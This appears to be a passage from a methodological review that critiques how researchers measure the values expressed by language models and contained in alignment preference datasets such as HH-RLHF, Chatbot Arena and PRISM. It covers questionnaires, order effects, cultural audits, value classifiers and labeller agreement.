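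The second figure is less damning than it sounds, because the human data are country averages. If country accounts for 10 per cent of the variance, a typical person's distance from their own country's average is √0.9/√0.2, or about 2.1, times the typical distance between two country averages. A model that answered exactly like one ordinary citizen would therefore also fail this test. The ratio of 6.14 is too large to explain this way.

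### Stable rankings and shifting scores

Answers to questions about concrete situations should depend less on how a model uses a rating scale. GYROval, a forced-choice test, contains 224 scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action. A model's score is the share of its choices that fall on the secular side of one axis or the emancipative side of another, both from Inglehart and Welzel's work. Didenko and colleagues gave the test to 20 models and varied the role the model played, the topic, the language and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

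The models' scores depended heavily on the role they were given. On average, models chose the secular or emancipative option in 57 per cent of cases when acting for a user and 80 per cent when judging someone else's behaviour. The ranking of the models varied less. Didenko and colleagues measured this with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every role produces the same ranking and averages 0.25 if the rankings for the four roles are random. It was 0.74 on the emancipative axis and 0.51 on the secular one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, but T-lite ranged from 4th to 19th on the emancipative axis. Switching from English to Russian or changing the temperature had little effect on the ranking.

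A team could therefore use such a test to find out which of two models makes emancipative choices more often, provided that the gap is large and both get the same scenarios. A score of "70 per cent emancipative" means little without the mix of roles and topics used in the test.

However, a bias toward the second option could also keep a ranking stable. The main test always presented the two options in the same order, and the secular or emancipative option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where a computer check could identify it. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore score high in every role and language. Didenko and colleagues acknowledge this risk and mention a pilot test that found no substantial order effect, but no record survives of that test's size or the models it used.

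Order effects are common enough to be a serious concern. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) showed models each pair of responses in both orders. Each of the 18 models with enough usable answers favoured either the first or the second option, choosing the first between 39 and 66 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Position preferences of this size could explain much of the 29-percentage-point gap between the lowest- and highest-scoring models in GYROval.

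### Questionnaires compared with written answers

Users mostly ask a model for advice rather than a rating, so Chetvergov and colleagues tested whether different ways of asking reveal the same values. They gave 35 open models and variants 5,144 situations. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs and wrote its own response. It also completed the 40-item version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire. Other programs then classified the written responses by which of Schwartz's ten values they supported.

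The median correlation between the questionnaire's ranking of the values and the ranking from the written responses was only 0.037 across the 14 models where the two could be compared. Didenko and colleagues cite this figure as a reason to test values in only one format.

The 0.037 figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the portraits and the situations were about different things. When the models rated responses to the same situations that they wrote about, the median correlation was 0.43 between ratings and written responses, and 0.73 between ratings and choices. The program that labelled the written responses also found no value in almost half of them, and the labels for every model fell short of the researchers' own standard for completeness. The figure may therefore understate how consistent the models' priorities are, but it is still a good reason not to use the questionnaire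 as a substitute for reading what a model writes.

GLM-4.7 responded differently to the same situation about divorce depending on the format. When rating responses, it rated advice about personal growth and finding support highest. When choosing between pairs, it consistently preferred a different response. In its own response, it recommended seeing a divorce lawyer and making a plan. A program that sorts these responses by value could easily produce three different profiles, even though the responses don't contradict each other.

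Didenko and colleagues summarise other evidence on whether human questionnaires are valid for models. One study found correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.3 between the weight a model gave to a value and its ratings of related actions. Another found correlations below 0.3 between models' stated values and their choices in a donation task. By contrast, Naama Rozen and colleagues recovered Schwartz's circle of values from models' answers when they used certain prompts.

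The circle is evidence that a model answers related questions in related ways. The model could have learned this pattern from human writing about values, and its answers might still not predict what it would advise. Psychologists have long known of a similar gap between stated values and actions in people, so a weak link does not by itself set models apart. But questionnaires do pick up real differences between people, as the human data of Meyer and colleagues confirm for personality. Researchers still have to establish that they do so for models.

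### Subtracting a country's score from a model's score

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash give the same Western advice to everyone. The models responded to ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or to leave ageing parents for a job abroad. The prompts signalled the user's country through the language, a sentence such as "I am from India", or both. The prompts for American users were in English, without such a sentence. Two other language models rated each of the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

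Jeripity Venkata matched each dilemma to a question in the World Values Survey, converted each country's average answer to the scale used for the models' replies, and subtracted it from the model's score. On average, the replies were 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was +1.85 for Nigeria, +0.82 for India and −0.43 for Japan. By model, it was about +0.9 for both GPT-5.4 and Claude, and +0.46 for Gemini. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models' replies lean towards Western individualism and reflect an outdated, overly collectivist picture of Japan.

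The numbers don't support these conclusions, because the two sets of scores share only the range from 1 to 5, and subtracting one from the other gives a meaningless result. A reply scores 3 if the AI judges think it balances the individual and the group, while a country scores 3 if its average answer to a survey question about something else falls in the middle of the scale.

According to Jeripity Venkata, 1 and 5 on the survey scale stand for the lowest and highest possible answers. But Japan scores exactly 5.00 on both divorce and religion, which would mean that every Japanese respondent gave the most extreme answer to both questions. The conversion to this scale more likely placed the most extreme countries at its ends, in which case a 3 doesn't mean a neutral opinion.

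Some of the survey questions also seem to be wrong. Jeripity Venkata uses question 71 for attitudes to authority and question 75 for attitudes to women's careers. But in the American data, question 71 is about confidence in the government (World Values Survey, 2024), and in the German data, question 75 is about confidence in universities (World Values Survey, 2023). If the question numbers in the audit are right, its largest gap for any dilemma, on women's careers after marriage, comes from comparing advice about marriage with confidence in universities.

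Replies to American users averaged 4.23, while the survey scores for the United States average 3.58 across the ten dilemmas. This gap of +0.65 is almost as large as the overall gap, although Western advice should produce hardly any gap for Americans. The gaps for Nigeria and Japan differ mostly because their survey scores differ. Replies averaged 3.91 for Nigerian users and 3.68 for Japanese users, while the survey scores average 2.05 for Nigeria and 4.11 for Japan.

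The dilemmas also make individualist replies more likely, because many of the users have already said what they want. The user with the family shop would rather study in another city, and another user writes that she does not want to give up her career. Advice that takes her wish seriously will look individualist whatever the model's values are. Judging that advice against the average opinion in her country also repeats the fallacy of division, since she has just explained how she differs from her family.

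Comparisons among the replies are more reliable, because the same judges scored them on the same scale. When users wrote in their country's main language, adding a sentence that named the country lowered the average score from 3.94 to 3.74, so the models adapted their advice a little. When the prompt named the country, switching from English to that language made Claude's replies 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist.

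### Agreement and disagreement within a country

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, avoid mismatched scales by giving models the same survey questions and answer options as people. They also use individual respondents' answers to study how much people in a country agree. Their data cover ten countries and 12 topics from the World Values Survey. They gave ten models six different prompts for each country, producing 60 sets of answers.

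Pothugunta and Lalor used cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology. It correlates each respondent's answers with every other respondent's. If most respondents answer alike, one common pattern explains much of the variance in these correlations. The method then calculates a consensus answer to each question, giving more weight to respondents whose answers follow the pattern closely. Pothugunta and Lalor did this separately for people and models, then compared the consensus answers and the strength of agreement.

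On religious values, the models' consensus answers matched people's on every question in five ethnically diverse countries and on 80 per cent of questions in five less diverse ones. But the models agreed with each other more than people did, with their common pattern explaining about 17 percentage points more of the variance. On science and technology, the consensus answers matched on fewer than half the questions, yet the models still agreed with each other more than people did. On happiness and well-being in the less diverse countries, the models agreed with each other much less than people did, by about 30 points.

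A team that replaced a country's labellers with prompted models might therefore get the usual answer on religion right but lose much of the disagreement. How much it lost would depend on the models it chose. The 60 sets of answers are not a sample of people. Five of the ten models belong to the Qwen family, so some of the agreement between models may come from similar training. Adding more Qwen models could make the group look even more uniform.

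The human figures can mislead too. In a country evenly divided over tradition, the split could be the main pattern and explain most of the variance. Pothugunta and Lalor ignore the sign when they calculate how closely a person follows the pattern, so they would count people in both camps as close to the consensus. The country would appear to agree strongly on an answer between the two camps that almost nobody holds. Counting how many people chose each answer would reveal the split.

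## Which value categories alignment datasets declare and contain

A team can read a dataset to find out which values a model might learn from it, without training the model first. The values the team finds may differ from the dataset's declared framework, which is the value taxonomy its makers say they used.

*VALUEFLOW* (2026) lists six datasets that declare a framework. Two use Schwartz's values, and one, ValuePrism, covers values together with rights and duties. The other three use Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns under headings such as care, loyalty and authority. General-purpose training data can declare much less. Annotators for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of about 169,000 preference pairs, only had to say which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. Those replies still express values, but someone has to label them to identify which ones, and the result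 depends heavily on the available labels.

### An early audit of three datasets

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) is an early audit of the values in alignment data. To build a taxonomy, the researchers searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy and ethics, for "human value" and collected 2,361 papers. They removed duplicates, papers they couldn't open, items that weren't research articles and 1,623 papers they judged irrelevant to AI, which left 120. They assigned each paper the main value it discussed and grouped these values into seven categories.

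Five members of the team then labelled 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF, giving each one category. They had first discussed the definitions at length and independently labelled the same 200 examples, reaching a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This high agreement shows only that colleagues who had worked out the definitions together applied them in the same way. If the 200 examples had the same mix of categories as the full sample, only about six concerned justice, so the figure is weak evidence of agreement on that category.

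Obi and colleagues used the hand labels to train a classifier, a program that assigns each text to a category. They ran it on HH-RLHF, Alpaca GPT-4 (52,002 instructions with answers written by GPT-4) and WebGPT Comparisons (19,578 questions with pairs of answers). People checked 500 of the classifier's labels and found 84 per cent correct. The table gives the shares for the two largest categories and the smallest.

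| Category | HH-RLHF, preferred | HH-RLHF, rejected | Alpaca GPT-4 | WebGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 66.56% | 78.17% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 26.45% | 5.67% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.17% | 0.04% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets are oriented towards useful information and underrepresent social and civic values. They worry that models trained on such data will perform poorly in law enforcement or medicine, where those values matter.

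### How the seven categories compare with Schwartz's ten

The next table matches the categories to Schwartz's values. The matches are approximate and are based on the sub-values that Obi and colleagues list under each category. The percentages are shares of the 6,501 hand-labelled examples.

| Category | Share | Some of its sub-values | Closest of Schwartz's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% | Efficiency; fulfilling a desire | None |
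| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.7% | Competence; creativity | Achievement; self-direction |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% | Obeying the law; trustworthiness | Conformity; benevolence |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% | Courtesy; restraint; humility | Conformity; part of tradition; part of universalism |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% | Kindness; generosity | Benevolence |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% | Pleasure; security; care for the environment | Hedonism; security; universalism |
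| Justice and rights | 3.1% | Equality; fairness; autonomy | Universalism; self-direction |
| **No category** | – | – | **Stimulation; power; customs and religion (the rest of tradition)** |

The largest category, information seeking, has no counterpart because it is not a value in the psychologists' sense. People seek information from an assistant whatever their goals. Obi's team put a question about where to get a flu vaccination under information seeking and one about losing ten pounds under well-being, though both are practical questions about health. Two thirds of the hand labels fall in the first two categories, so the labels mainly record that people ask assistants questions.

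Obi and colleagues compared their taxonomy with Schwartz's. They argue that his values describe general human motivation and don't translate into what an AI system does. It's true that none of the ten values fits a question about which branch of the military has the most personnel, but a labeller could mark such a question as expressing no value. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) reports that in a dataset labelled with Schwartz's values, only about 51 per cent of sentences expressed any value. Value Imprint's labellers, by contrast, had to choose one of the seven categories every time.

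The gaps at the bottom of the table probably come from the sources. Writers in ethics journals presumably discuss the desire for power or excitement less often than justice, and the filter for relevance to AI may have removed some of what they wrote. Rokeach and Schwartz also started from lists that scholars had drawn up, but they asked thousands of people to rate or rank the values. Schwartz could check whether people's answers to the items meant for one value were correlated. Obi and colleagues grouped their sub-values by judgement alone, and acknowledge that the taxonomy is mainly Western.

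Well-being, for example, combines pleasure with security and order, although Schwartz places pleasure in a different part of his circle from the other two. A rise in the category's share would not show whether the data had become more hedonistic or more cautious. In the family shop example, a labeller would probably file the whole exchange under information seeking because the user asks what to do. A labeller who looked only at the answers might put answer B under justice, which includes autonomy, but would find no category for keeping up a family's customs.

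### What the counts leave out

The share of each value is almost the same in the preferred and rejected replies in HH-RLHF. The share for wisdom and knowledge differs by 0.13 percentage points, or about 220 of 169,352 examples, and the share for justice is equal. If annotators had systematically preferred replies that expressed one of these values, its share should be higher among the preferred replies. The counts therefore reflect the topics of the conversations rather than the values annotators preferred.

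The format of the data largely explains this. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes each HH-RLHF pair as a single conversation with two alternative final replies, so most of the text can be identical. The category also often follows from the user's request. Obi's team filed one exchange under justice because the user asked how to buy a slave, although the assistant only asked whether the user was sure. The classifier also took at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, as input. If it dropped the end of longer conversations, as such software normally does, its input often excluded the reply that differed.

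The audit could not have detected a preference in the other two datasets. Obi and colleagues used only the first answer to each WebGPT question, whether or not annotators preferred it, and Alpaca has only one answer per instruction.

Equal totals could also hide differences that cancel out, for example if annotators preferred the more tolerant reply about religion but the less tolerant one about politics. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compared the stances of the two replies in each pair in HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, and found little difference in most pairs. The similarity is therefore probably real, though more detailed comparisons of the replies may still find differences.

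A category label also doesn't record whether a text supports the value or attacks it. In one HH-RLHF example, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the assistant suggests changing the definition of "woman". An annotator had preferred this reply, and Obi's team filed it under civility and tolerance. They report it as an unethical response, but it still counts toward civility in the totals. Two of the six datasets in the *VALUEFLOW* list also record only which value a text concerns.

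Shares can also mislead because they always add up to 100 per cent. If 20 of 1,000 examples concern justice, its share is 2 per cent. Adding 1,000 trivia questions halves that share, although a model would still train on the same 20 examples.

Classifier errors matter most for rare values. If a value's true share is p, the classifier finds a fraction h of its examples and it wrongly adds a fraction f of all the others, then

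observed share = h·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose that h is 0.8 and f is 0.01. A value with a true share of 2 per cent then appears to have 2.6 per cent, and a value that is entirely absent appears to have 1 per cent. A team that has measured h and f by hand can correct the count:

p = (observed share − f) / (h − f)

But h and f can differ between datasets, and Obi and colleagues trained their classifier only on HH-RLHF. The 0.04 per cent for justice in WebGPT is about eight answers, too few to conclude anything except that justice is rare there.

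Even within HH-RLHF, people assigned 3.12 per cent of the sample to justice, while the classifier assigned only 1.76 per cent of the full dataset. Sampling error explains only about 0.4 points of that gap. The classifier scored well on justice in its own test, with an F1 of 0.88 (F1 penalises both missed and false labels, and 1 is perfect), so either it did worse on the rest of the data or the sample was not typical.

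### Newer counts

Later researchers have counted values in other ways and reached different results. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF. They rejected Schwartz's values because these presume an agent with coherent preferences and are hard to express in a conversation. Instead, they had a language model describe one or more values in each answer in its own words. They then picked 15 values and, for each one, counted the pairs in which only one answer expressed it.

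Empathy was the most common of the 15 values, with 66,509 pairs, followed by honesty with 31,483. Justice had 3,590 and violence 637. In Value Imprint, empathy and helpfulness made up only 6 per cent of the hand labels. Much of this difference probably comes from the methods. Arora and colleagues can count an answer that comforts a worried user while explaining a medical test towards empathy, whereas Obi's team had to label it as either empathy or information. Arora and colleagues also chose their 15 values from three groups (social, protective and personal), so their count can't show whether values connected with information are more common.

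The count for empathy is also the least reliable. Arora and colleagues drew 100 answers for each value and showed each answer to three people, who could tick any of four values or none. At least one person ticked the value the answer was drawn for in 99 per cent of the violence answers, but in 38 per cent of the empathy answers. Arora and colleagues suggest that people expect an assistant to be empathetic and tick empathy only when an answer shows more of it than usual. This resembles the reference-group effect in surveys, with other assistants as the comparison group.

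Free wording can also make similar answers look different. If the model describes one answer as showing "empathy" and the other as showing "understanding", the pair counts as differing in empathy even if the answers are equally kind. Some of the 66,509 pairs may differ only in this way. Annotators preferred the answer labelled with empathy in 47 per cent of the pairs that differed in empathy, and the answer labelled with justice in 52 per cent of the pairs that differed in justice, so neither label was much related to their preferences. They preferred the violent answer less often, in 36 per cent of the pairs that differed in violence.

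Bhatia and colleagues also examined instruction data, which has no rejected answers to compare. They selected conversations similar to 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and the death penalty, and had GPT-4o classify each as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. In WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots, 72.3 per cent of the selected conversations were neutral. In the original Alpaca dataset, whose answers come from an older model than GPT-4, 67 per cent were supportive.

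Bhatia and colleagues call these stances values, but by Schwartz's standard they are attitudes. The 67 per cent also combines support for things as different as gender equality and the death penalty. Of the 500 neutral WildChat conversations that the researchers examined more closely, 62 per cent were refusals rather than balanced answers.

The Alpaca result suggests that text which looks purely informative can still favour some values over others, since Value Imprint put 93 per cent of the GPT-4 version of that dataset under wisdom or information seeking. The comparison is loose because the answers in the two versions differ.

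### Merging datasets built on different frameworks

Datasets that declare a framework seem easier to interpret, but combining them can make the declarations meaningless. In *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning*, Zeng and Mai (2026) merged three such datasets into one of 421,662 examples.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced the first dataset, ETHICS, which has more than 130,000 examples in five categories: justice, deontology, virtue ethics, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. Deontology judges actions by duties and rules. According to *JETHICS* (2025), which describes a Japanese counterpart, utilitarianism judges actions by overall well-being, virtue ethics looks at a person's character, and the commonsense category rests on no particular theory. Schwartz's value dimensions are goals that a person ranks, whereas deontology, virtue ethics and utilitarianism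 are theories of what makes conduct good. For example, two people who care equally about benevolence can disagree about whether a kind lie is wrong.

Kumar and Jurgens (2025) introduced the second dataset, UniMoral, in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* They gave annotators moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The dilemmas came from Reddit and from American and European psychological tests, which a language model used to generate variations. A program then translated them from English. Speakers of all six languages therefore judged situations from largely the same sources, and dilemmas typical of only one culture could easily be missing. Annotators chose an action and rated from 1 to 5 how relevant each of four ethical principles was to their decision. Kumar and Jurgens also built a cultural profile of each annotator from Hofstede's questionnaire, although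 its dimensions describe countries rather than individuals.

*Social Chemistry 101* (2020) introduced the third dataset, Social-Chem-101, which contains rules of thumb about everyday behaviour, labelled with moral foundations. According to *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), the situations it covers came from sources such as Reddit confessions and the American advice column Dear Abby. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers labelled the data, but the public version omits their age, gender and income, so users can't tell from it whose norms the dataset records.

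Zeng and Mai first converted the labels to a common format, in which 1 means morally right and 0 means morally wrong. This changed the meaning of some labels. In UniMoral, they turned relevance ratings of 4 and 5 into "right" and ratings of 1 and 2 into "wrong", and dropped the 3s. For example, an annotator who would return a lost wallet out of good character might give following rules a 1, meaning that rules had nothing to do with the decision. The merged dataset then labels returning the wallet as wrong under deontology.

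Something similar happened to the utilitarian part of ETHICS, which pairs one situation with a less pleasant one. In the merged data, choosing the less pleasant situation counts as morally wrong, even if it is only a dull evening.

Each dataset still lacked labels for the other framework. ETHICS and UniMoral had no moral foundations, and Social-Chem-101 had no ethical theories. Zeng and Mai trained two classifiers to fill the gaps:

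- One learned from ETHICS and UniMoral. It takes a scenario and the name of an approach, such as deontology or virtue ethics, and predicts right or wrong. Zeng and Mai used it to label each Social-Chem-101 scenario under six approaches.
- The other learned from Social-Chem-101. It takes a scenario and a moral foundation, and predicts a rating from 0 to 4. Zeng and Mai used it to label ETHICS and UniMoral.

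The first classifier had an overall F1 score of 0.91, with scores for individual approaches ranging from 0.79 for commonsense morality to 0.97 for virtue ethics. These results exclude rights-based ethics, one of the six approaches. The second classifier was much weaker, with an F1 score of 0.53. It gave the exact rating in 54 per cent of cases and came within one point in 96 per cent. But the weights that Zeng and Mai report for handling rare ratings suggest that about nine in ten ratings are 2, 3 or 4, so a program that always answered 3 would come within one point almost as often, about 90 per cent of the time.

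Zeng and Mai tested each classifier on the kind of data it was trained on, then used it to label data from other sources. They report no scenarios that people had labelled under both frameworks, which they would need to check the filled-in labels. Robinson's state percentages lacked the same kind of overlap. Any relationship between moral foundations and ethical theories in the merged dataset therefore comes from the classifiers, not from human judgements.

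Filling the gaps also assumes that any scenario written for one framework has a definite answer under the other. For example, someone could reasonably label the rule of thumb "it is selfish to leave the family shop" as loyalty. The classifier must then label the scenario right or wrong under utilitarianism, which depends on how everyone involved would fare, and the rule doesn't include that information. It must also label the scenario under justice, because it has no "does not apply" option. Survey research gives little reason to expect one framework to substitute for another, since even Schwartz's and Inglehart's dimensions are only weakly related among individuals.

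Zeng and Mai acknowledge that the source data are mostly in English and that prediction errors add noise. Users can limit this noise because each example includes its source, which shows whether people or a classifier supplied the label. However, the common format drops the UniMoral annotators' moral and cultural profiles, so users can't tell from the merged data whether people with different backgrounds judged a dilemma differently.

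Zeng and Mai mixed the moral data with general instruction data in different proportions and trained a small language model on each mixture. They tested whether the model's stated values matched the actions it chose. The score rose from 0.8485 with no moral data to 0.8521 when moral data made up 10 per cent of the mixture, then fell to 0.8378 at 70 per cent. They trained only one model per mixture, so differences this small could be chance. The test also rewards only consistency, so a model that rejected kindness and then chose the unkind action would pass.

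## Which values the preferred answers favour, and whether labellers can tell

Counts like Value Imprint's show what the conversations in a dataset are about. To find out which values the annotators rewarded when they chose their preferred answers during the dataset's construction, a team has to compare the two answers in each preference pair. Labellers, who can be people or language models, later judge which answer expresses a given value more. The team then checks how often the annotators preferred that answer.

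### Scoring a value within pairs

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, present software for audits of this kind. A language model reads both answers and picks the one with more of a trait, such as politeness, or reports that the trait doesn't separate them. The score for the trait is

strength = relevance × (2p − 1)

Relevance is the share of all pairs in which the labeller picked one answer over the other, and p is the share of those pairs in which the annotators preferred the labeller's pick. The term 2p − 1 is Cohen's kappa with chance agreement set at one half. A trait's strength is relevance multiplied by 2p − 1, which equals the number of pairs in which the annotators preferred the labeller's pick minus the number in which they preferred the other answer, divided by the number of pairs in the dataset.

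Here is an invented audit of 1,000 pairs:

| | Tradition | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which at least one answer expresses the value | 40 | 400 |
| Pairs in which one answer expresses it more | 25 | 150 |
| Pairs in which annotators preferred that answer | 8 (32%) | 105 (70%) |
| 95% interval for that percentage | 17% to 52% | 62% to 77% |
| Kappa (2p − 1) | −0.36 | +0.40 |
| Strength | −0.009 | +0.060 |

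Tradition's kappa is almost as far from zero as benevolence's, so in the few pairs where tradition was at stake, annotators went against it nearly as consistently as they went for benevolence. Tradition's strength is close to zero because those pairs are rare. A team that reports only strength can't tell whether annotators ignored a value or the answers seldom raised it.

The 32 per cent is also misleading on its own, because it comes from only 25 pairs and its interval includes 50 per cent. If annotators had no view on tradition, a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, would still occur about 11 per cent of the time. A team that tested ten values this rare would have roughly a two in three chance of finding at least one such split by luck. Estimating the percentage to within ten points either way would take about 84 pairs that differ on tradition. At this rate, that means a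 dataset of about 3,400 pairs, which makes it hard to measure preferences on values that public preference data seldom cover.

Frequency, direction and certainty therefore need separate columns. Counting values across all preferred and all rejected answers, as Value Imprint did, would make the result even less clear. Benevolence would appear in 355 preferred answers and 295 rejected ones, a modest difference, because both answers express it equally in 250 pairs.

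### What annotators favoured

Findeis and colleagues tested 40 traits on 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on answers from two models. The strongest preference was for structured formatting, at +0.17, which means that in every 100 pairs the better-structured answer won 17 more times than it lost. Longer answers (+0.16) and factual correctness (+0.11) came next. Visitors tended to reject answers that were concise (−0.09) or avoidant in tone (−0.07).

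In MultiPref, two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. The three groups favoured much the same traits, but to different degrees. The strength of the preference for longer answers was about 0.31 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and the model may follow simpler rules of thumb. In PRISM, where people discussed controversial and value-laden topics, annotators also favoured long, confident and factually correct answers, but they preferred politer and less casual language.

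Most of the 40 traits describe an answer's style, and few resemble values in Schwartz's sense. Politeness is somewhat related to conformity, and empathy to benevolence. The traits also overlap, since a longer answer has room for more examples and more formatting. An audit of values that ignored length could easily conclude that annotators preferred benevolent answers when they actually preferred thorough ones.

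In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) find traits in the data rather than choosing them in advance. They convert each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns 32 features, or recurring ways in which the answers differ, and describes each difference using only a few of them. A language model names each feature from examples, and the researchers drop names that don't fit other pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred to another of the same length.

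They applied this to seven datasets and reported how often each feature occurs and how much it changes an answer's chance of winning. In the Arena data, refusing a request occurred in 16 per cent of pairs and lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the refused requests were toxic, so annotators often chose the less safe answer. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, answering violent or illegal requests instead of refusing them lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. Flippant jokes raised an answer's chance of winning in the Arena and Reddit data and lowered it in HH-RLHF. Preferences can cancel out when a team merges such datasets.

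Movva and colleagues also examined which differences a dataset can reveal. Annotators for PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models, and on topics such as abortion they differ mainly in whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model asked for four answers with diverse values, and they differ much more in what they recommend. If both answers in every pair treat tradition alike, annotators' choices can't show what they think of it, however many annotators there are.

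In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, the largest effect in the table that Movva and colleagues publish. Annotators were probably rejecting off-topic answers, because when Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation, since 75 per cent of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. But Schwartz puts care for nature under universalism, so a value audit would report that annotators strongly opposed that part of it. A model trained on these pairs could also learn to avoid sustainability when it is relevant.

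### When principles conflict

A person's priorities are easiest to see when two values can't both be satisfied, and Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, looked for such cases in preference data. They took 21 principles for AI behaviour, such as being helpful, rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech. For each pair and principle, GPT-4o picked the answer that followed the principle better (scored +1 or −1) or neither (0). This sorts the pairs into three groups:

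- consensus, in which at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other
- conflict, in which two principles favour different answers
- indifference, in which no principle favours either answer

In one conflict from HH-RLHF, a user asks how to convince a friend that atheism is right. One answer asks how belief in God might be good for the friend, and the other asks how the user wants to persuade the friend. GPT-4o judged the first answer more balanced and less harmful, and the second more helpful and obedient. The annotator preferred the first answer.

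Principles conflicted in only 15 to 20 per cent of pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Each principle gave no preference between the two answers in more than half of the pairs. When principles conflicted in HH-RLHF, annotators most often sided with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They usually chose against helpfulness, obedience and free speech. This ordering partly reflects the task, since this part of HH-RLHF is about avoiding harm.

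Annotators also chose against the consensus in 28.9 per cent of the consensus pairs in HH-RLHF and 14.4 per cent in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary. That is too strong, because a consensus can rest on one minor principle, and the annotator may have had a good reason not covered by the 21 principles. The consensus also depends on how GPT-4o interpreted the answers. In HH-RLHF, GPT-4o chose against it in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 9.3 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6 per cent, even though the models, unlike the annotators, could decline to choose. Some of the 28.9 per cent probably reflects disagreement about what the principles mean.

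### Whether labellers recognise the same values

All these audits depend on the labellers. Findeis and colleagues checked theirs by having two members of the team label 101 pairs for ten traits. When both thought a trait applied, they picked the same answer 88 per cent of the time, with an average kappa of 0.60. They agreed less on whether a trait applied at all, with an average kappa of 0.34 and a kappa of only 0.09 for politeness. Two people are a small test, but the result suggests that labellers disagree more about how often a value occurs than about which answer expresses it more. If so, the figures of 40 and 25 in the invented audit would be less reliable than the choice of answer within each pair.

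People also disagree about which values ordinary text expresses. *Whose Values?* (2025) collected 32,370 labels from 1,079 people, who marked which of Schwartz's values they saw in 5,211 social media posts. Agreement was low, both among people and between people and language models. Predictions tailored to how one person labels matched that person's labels better than other people's labels did. Some of the disagreement must therefore be consistent from post to post, because random carelessness can't be predicted.

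The instructions can also cause disagreement. A labelling guide in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) treats "I never went to church" as expressing tradition, with a negative stance towards it. A labeller without this rule might mark the sentence as having nothing to do with tradition, or as evidence for it. In a pairwise audit, asking which answer supports a value more is clearer than asking which one expresses it more.

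#### Which values models mix up

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can name the main value in a short text. It used 1,000 Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values, and analysed 20 models. The models' first choice was right 68.3 per cent of the time, and their top three included the right value 89.2 per cent of the time.

In 50.9 per cent of the errors, the models chose a neighbour of the correct value on the circle, about twice the 24.4 per cent expected if each model had spread its wrong labels at random. They chose an opposite value in 6.4 per cent, against an expected 10.8 per cent. Many errors went mainly one way. Models labelled 29.5 per cent of the universalism texts as benevolence but only 2.9 per cent of the benevolence texts as universalism. They also labelled 13.7 per cent of the tradition texts as conformity,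 against 2.3 per cent the other way. Such errors don't cancel out, so an audit would overcount benevolence and undercount universalism however large the dataset.

Models recognised only 60.5 per cent of the tradition texts. At that rate, a labeller would find about 15 of the 25 pairs that differ on tradition in the invented audit, and the interval would widen further.

These scores are probably higher than the models would achieve on ordinary text. Chetvergov and colleagues took the official labels from two other models, kept only the texts on which those two agreed, and then selected the highest-scoring ones. People found even these texts hard to label. Two human annotators chose the same value for 62.4 per cent of them, although they had definitions that the tested models lacked. However, at least one of the two chose the official label for 95 per cent of the texts, so many of their disagreements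 were between plausible readings.

#### Why an opposite costs more than a neighbour

Suppose that in 100 pairs one answer supports conservation and the other supports openness to change, and annotators preferred the conservation answer in 70. If the labeller calls tradition "conformity" in 20 of these pairs, the figures for those two values change, but the figure for conservation is still 70 per cent. If the labeller instead mixes up the two sides in a random 20 per cent of pairs, some votes for conservation count as votes for openness and the other way round. The figure becomes

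0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 per cent

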